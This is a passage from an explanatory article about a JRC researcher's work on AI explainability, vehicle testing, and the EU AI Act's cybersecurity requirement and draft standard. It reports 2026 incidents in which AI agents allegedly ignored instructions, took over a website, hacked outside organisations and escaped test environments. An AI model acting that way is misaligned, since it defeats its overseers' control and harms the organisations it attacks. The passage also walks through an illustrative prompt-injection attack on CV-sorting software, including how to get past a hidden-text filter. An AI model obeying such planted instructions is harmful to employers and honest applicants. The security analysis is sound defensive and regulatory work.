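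The provider can usually choose among several technically correct explanations. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman she would have received a loan if she had earned more, been in her job longer and asked for a smaller amount. This explanation is true, but it hides discrimination by leaving out that she would also have received the loan if she were a man.

This is a serious objection to explanation as a safeguard, and better explanation software will not remove it. Junklewitz and his colleagues did not answer it directly, but they had never relied on explanation alone and would presumably point to the other safeguards. That answer works only in part, because under the GDPR the organisation that uses the system carries out its own impact assessment, so the bank would again choose what to disclose. The 2020 report contains a stronger answer. It suggests that third parties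 could audit algorithms and that these audits might develop into certification. An outside auditor with access to the model could change the applicant's sex and see whether the decision changes.

### Explanations in vehicle testing

Junklewitz was one of six organisers of an online JRC workshop on self-driving and partly automated vehicles, held on 29 and 30 March 2022 with 36 participants and 14 talks. Kriston, Hamon and colleagues summarised the results in *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles* (2023).

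Current tests treat the vehicle as a black box and put it through a limited number of traffic scenarios. The experts concluded that the situations that are difficult for a machine can be very different from those that are difficult for a human driver, so a test that is hard for people may not be the right one for a machine. In one talk, researchers from Ben-Gurion University described how briefly displayed images had made commercial driver-assistance systems react to obstacles that weren't there.

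Patrick Seiniger of BASt, Germany's federal road research institute, presented partly random tests as a remedy. If manufacturers don't know the exact test in advance, they have to build a system that works in general. This is the 2020 idea of testing across varied conditions, but harder to game.

Explanations have a more modest and realistic purpose here than in the law papers. They can help an examiner check whether a car passed for the right reason, for instance because it recognised a pedestrian and not some artificial feature of the test track. Kriston and colleagues thought this might be the only suitable use of explanations during testing. They also wanted engineers, regulators and accident investigators to agree on a vocabulary for acceptable explanations.

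Conflicts of interest arise here as well. Martens and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer that blames a crash on road conditions and omits its car's delayed braking. An explanation could count as evidence in a safety test only if the examiner produced it or could at least check it.

### The 2021 interview

In August 2021, Junklewitz, an amateur musician, answered questions about art and AI for the European Science Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion*. He compared AI to a paintbrush and expected it to mass-produce cheap designs, much as factories do chairs. He thought a system with enough training could combine patterns into something people would see as new. But he thought AI art was unlikely to stand on its own "anytime soon, if ever", because general AI was still far off.

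He also said that people give an AI system its information, rules and ways of processing data, and that "it never steps outside of these boundaries". He therefore found it more useful and less dangerous to regard AI as a tool than as something capable of agency. That view would remind people that problems with AI, such as biased decisions, are ultimately due to human factors, and it would encourage workers who keep hearing that AI will change their jobs.

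The remark about boundaries is no longer true, though it was a reasonable description of the systems of 2021 and was made in an interview about art, not a risk assessment. In September 2026 the Commission was investigating an incident in which thousands of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had allegedly ignored instructions and taken over a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). By October it was also looking into agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that had hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face (a site for sharing AI models) and three other companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing'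 OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could begin in December 2026.

The claim about human factors is harder to refute, since people built these agents and designed the test environments, but it is too general to help anyone contain an agent that ignores instructions. The 2020 report is a better guide, although Junklewitz and his co-authors also thought human-level AI unlikely for decades. They warned that a system, whatever its specifications, could do harm if people gave it autonomy without safeguards to monitor it. It is unclear whether Junklewitz has publicly revised his 2021 view.

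## What has he done on AI cybersecurity and the EU AI Act?

Junklewitz was first author of the JRC's 2023 report on the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. He and his co-authors argued that a company can make an AI system secure enough even if nobody can fully secure the model inside it, but that this won't work for every high-risk system. He also worked on a 2024 paper about the same difficulty and on JRC studies of the technical standards behind the Act. As of December 2026, the cybersecurity standard is still a draft, and the EU has postponed the requirement until December 2027 at the earliest.

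### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their life, according to the final text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. Providers must declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article does not require them to declare how secure it is.

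Paragraph 4, on robustness, covers errors and faults, which a provider can guard against with backups or a fail-safe plan. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, covers attacks, in which outsiders exploit a weakness to change how the system is used, what it produces or how well it performs. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, match the two paragraphs to what machine-learning researchers call non-adversarial and adversarial robustness. Junklewitz and his colleagues usually count resistance to attacks as part of "robustness", so the Act uses the word more narrowly than they do.

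Paragraph 5 lists five AI-specific dangers: data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with a pretrained component), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks (extracting private data or details of the model) and model flaws (a general term for weaknesses in the model itself).

Providers must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control" such attacks, but only where appropriate. The Act sets no threshold for passing, such as a maximum share of adversarial examples that may fool a system. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but that provision doesn't mention cybersecurity. Nolte and his co-authors found legal shortcomings in these provisions and hoped their analysis would help the people writing the standards.

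Paragraph 5 is about outsiders, so it fits poorly when an AI agent breaks out of a test environment on its own, as in the incidents of 2026.

### The 2023 report

The Joint Research Centre published *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* on 11 September 2023. Junklewitz is listed first, followed by Hamon, Antoine-Alexandre André, Tatjana Evas, Josep Soler Garrido and Sanchez. The order suggests that he led the work, though it doesn't show which arguments were his.

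The six analysed the Commission's proposal of April 2021 because the final law did not exist yet. The proposal named only data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws. The final law added model poisoning and confidentiality attacks, along with duties to detect, respond to and resolve attacks. The report's reasoning still applies because it depends on the duty falling on the AI system, which did not change.

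A model turns inputs into outputs. The system includes the model as well as the software that prepares the data, the interfaces and anything else the product needs to work. Protecting the model alone is not enough, because an attacker who can copy the database doesn't need to fool the model. But if the model has a weakness that nobody knows how to remove, the provider may be able to use another part of the system to stop an attacker from reaching it or to limit the damage.

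This is why the provider has to start with a security risk assessment. The same image classifier could sort holiday photographs or guide a surgical robot, and an attack that is a nuisance in one product could kill someone in the other. The provider can't tell which measures are appropriate until it has worked out who might attack the system, how, and with what consequences. Junklewitz and his co-authors wanted the assessment to follow the design of the system, and the provider to choose the security measures after that.

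They also wanted providers to combine proven security practices with controls made for AI. Passwords, encryption and software updates remain necessary because AI systems run on ordinary computers, but these measures do nothing against adversarial examples, which enter the system as normal inputs. Providers need AI-specific controls for those, such as training the model on known attacks. They also have to continue this security work after the product goes on sale.

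The report also describes the limits of these techniques. Measures elsewhere in the system can often make up for a weak model, but not always. For some high-risk systems that use emerging AI technologies, the six wrote, "it may not be feasible to achieve compliance" with the requirement. A provider in that position could not lawfully sell the system for a high-risk use. The Commission's own scientists were thus telling policymakers that the law could keep some products off the market, and that better paperwork would not help. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge also says in a post that Article 15 runs into unsolved technical problems.

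### An illustrative case: software that sorts CVs

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among the high-risk uses. The following example uses the 2023 report's reasoning, but it is not from the report and its numbers are invented.

1. The provider describes the whole system. Applicants upload CVs to a website, a program extracts the text, a language model scores it, a database stores the scores, and a recruiter sees a ranked list.
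2. The provider assesses the risks. An applicant could hide an instruction in white text on a white page, telling the model to give a top score. Someone could tamper with the old hiring records used in training, or question the model until it reveals details of earlier applicants. A thief could ignore the model and steal the database.
3. Ordinary controls come next. Encryption and strict access rights protect the database and the hiring records, and logs show who changed what.
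4. The provider then adds AI-specific controls. A filter compares the text that the model receives with what a person would see on the page, and testers try to fool the model with manipulated CVs.
5. The provider decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and repeats the exercise when the model, the data or the known attacks change.

If the model falls for 20% of CVs with hidden instructions, it performs badly on its own. But if the filter catches 95% of these CVs, only 1% (0.20 × 0.05) succeed against the system as a whole. This illustrates the report's argument that a system can be acceptable even when its model isn't.

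The multiplication is valid only if the filter and the model fail independently, and an attacker will try to prevent this. An applicant who learns about the filter can put the instruction in visible text, worded like an ordinary sentence. The filter then catches nothing, and the success rate goes back to 20%. The remaining safeguard is the recruiter, who may notice a weak candidate at the top of the list. The system-level argument is sound, but the provider has to test the defences together, against someone who knows how they work.

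Software that controls a safety function in real time may have no equivalent of the recruiter. If its model is also hard to protect, it could be one of the cases where the six authors doubted compliance was feasible.

### Gaps in the standards

Junklewitz worked on standards before the cybersecurity report. In *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan*, Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023), with Junklewitz as fourth of eight authors, compared the requirements of the proposed Act with the standards that JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards, was then considering. They found that international standards already covered part of the requirements and that the committee planned to fill many of the remaining gaps with European standards. For the rest, they pointed to other existing standards or suggested what new ones should include. The reference list of *Interplay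 of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (2024) names him as seventh author of another report led by Soler Garrido.

In June 2023, a month after the standards analysis, he gave two presentations at ENISA's conference on AI cybersecurity, one on research and one on certification. Certification depends on research, because inspectors can't certify defences that researchers haven't yet developed.

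*Three Challenges to Secure AI Systems in the Context of AI Regulations* (2024), by Hamon, Junklewitz, Soler Garrido and Sanchez, examines the obstacles to complying with the cybersecurity requirement. It appeared in the journal *IEEE Access*, not as a JRC report, and seems to be Junklewitz's most recent publication on the subject.

The first challenge is that AI technologies are diverse and complex. A small decision tree and a large language model are very different targets for an attacker, so one checklist is unlikely to suit both.

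The second is assessing AI-specific risks. An assessor of ordinary software can look up known vulnerabilities and check whether the supplier has fixed them. But a neural network's weakness may be spread over millions of parameters, and the assessor may learn of it only when an attack works.

The third is building AI systems that are secure by design, meaning that developers deal with security from the beginning. This is difficult when much of a system's behaviour comes from its training data rather than from code that developers wrote and can inspect.

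Hamon and colleagues concluded that there were no established security practices tailored to AI systems, and they called for more research and for cooperation between sectors. Their conclusion is compatible with the more optimistic tone of the 2023 analysis of the work plan, because a committee can schedule a standard on adversarial examples long before anyone has a reliable defence to include in it.

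The JRC continued this work in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (Soler Garrido, De Nigris and colleagues, 2024), a brief on what the Commission expected from the standards. Its seven authors included Sanchez, Evas and André, but not Junklewitz or Hamon. The JRC acknowledged in the brief that drafting had been slower than the participants expected, partly because the committees found it hard to agree on what each standard should cover.

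### The draft cybersecurity standard

CEN-CENELEC's draft, prEN 18282, is meant to turn Article 15(5) into instructions for engineers. The provider first describes the system's circumstances, then identifies its vulnerabilities, threats and risks, and only then selects measures. For each of the five dangers in the Act, the draft has a separate passage on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. Later chapters cover testing, including by "red teams" who play the attacker, and how much testers should assume an attacker knows.

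The draft also covers indirect prompt injection, which Article 15 does not mention. In this attack, someone plants instructions in a document or web page that an AI system will later read, like the white text in the CV. The Act's broad wording allowed the committee to include it.

The draft is close to the 2023 report in accepting that nobody can eliminate every AI-specific risk and that AI systems also need conventional security. But it leaves conventional security to other standards, so a provider who followed only prEN 18282 could defend the CV model well and still lose the database to a conventional attack.

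The draft seems more lenient than the report where techniques are immature. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. Junklewitz and his co-authors also allowed for measures outside the model, but warned that for some systems there might be no adequate substitute. The practical difference will depend on whether inspectors are willing to reject a justification.

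The public could comment on the standard until 15 July 2026, according to DIN, the German standards body. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, still lists it as under development, along with the standards on risk management, logging, transparency and human oversight. The quality management standard, EN 18286, is further ahead. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. EN 18286 was the first harmonised standard for the quality management of high-risk AI.

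Some providers may also be able to meet the requirement in Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of hardware and software products. The 2023 report considered this option, but standards for that law are also only beginning to appear. The first was published on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

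### The new deadlines

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those in Article 15, were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July that simplifies the Act, postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley, it entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the old deadline.

| High-risk system | Article 15 applies from |
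|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting CVs | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as surgical robots | 2 August 2028 |

If CEN-CENELEC publishes the cybersecurity standard in January 2027 as planned, the provider of the CV software will have more than ten months to apply it, though the presumption of conformity will take longer.

### Did the work influence the law or the standard?

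The clearest sign that Junklewitz's work may have influenced the law is weak. The final Article 15 includes model poisoning and confidentiality attacks, which were missing from the proposal. Junklewitz, Hamon and Sanchez had described both in 2020, but many other researchers had too. The 2023 report can't have been the source, because the European Parliament included both in its June 2023 amendments, three months before the report came out.

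The draft standard is a better candidate. Like the 2023 report, it places assessment of the particular system before the choice of measures and allows for some remaining risk. But security engineers have long worked this way with ordinary software, so the committee could have chosen this structure without reading the report. The foreword attributes the draft to a working group and names no individuals.

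The JRC supplied analysis to the people writing the standards, and Junklewitz is a named author of some of it. Outside the Commission, the Leverhulme Centre's post cites a 2021 paper by Hamon and others on the trade-offs between explanation, accuracy, security and privacy. This shows that scholars use the group's work, a more modest kind of influence.

### Can standards keep up with attackers?

CEN and CENELEC set up their AI committee in 2021 but first put a cybersecurity draft out for comment in 2026, whereas attackers can change their methods in an afternoon. Federica Casarosa, a legal scholar in Pisa, warned early about depending on standards. In *The risk of unreliable standards* (2024), she expected cyberattacks to become more frequent and more tailored to their victims.

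Attempts to go faster create their own problems. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that an AI standard could skip its final vote if the public consultation went well. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the committee uses this shortcut for prEN 18282, an expert who noticed a missing attack in the summer of 2026 will have to wait until the second edition for it to be addressed. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus. Outsiders also find the process hard to follow. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards are made, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency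 around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Junklewitz and his co-authors accept much of the premise. They answer that security has to be continuous, so a provider can't treat a standard as a one-time checklist. In the 2024 paper they added that security practice must keep evolving and that legal requirements and technical capabilities need constant realignment. A standard that tells providers how to look for threats goes out of date more slowly than one that lists approved defences. A provider who repeats the risk assessment properly should identify a new attack before the committee does.

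This is a good answer for a conscientious provider but less useful to an inspector, because two companies can follow the same steps and accept very different levels of risk. The draft standard is meant to provide objective criteria for judging whether a measure is adequate. Without agreed tests behind those criteria, an inspector who doubts that the CV software is secure enough will have little basis for disputing the provider's own opinion.
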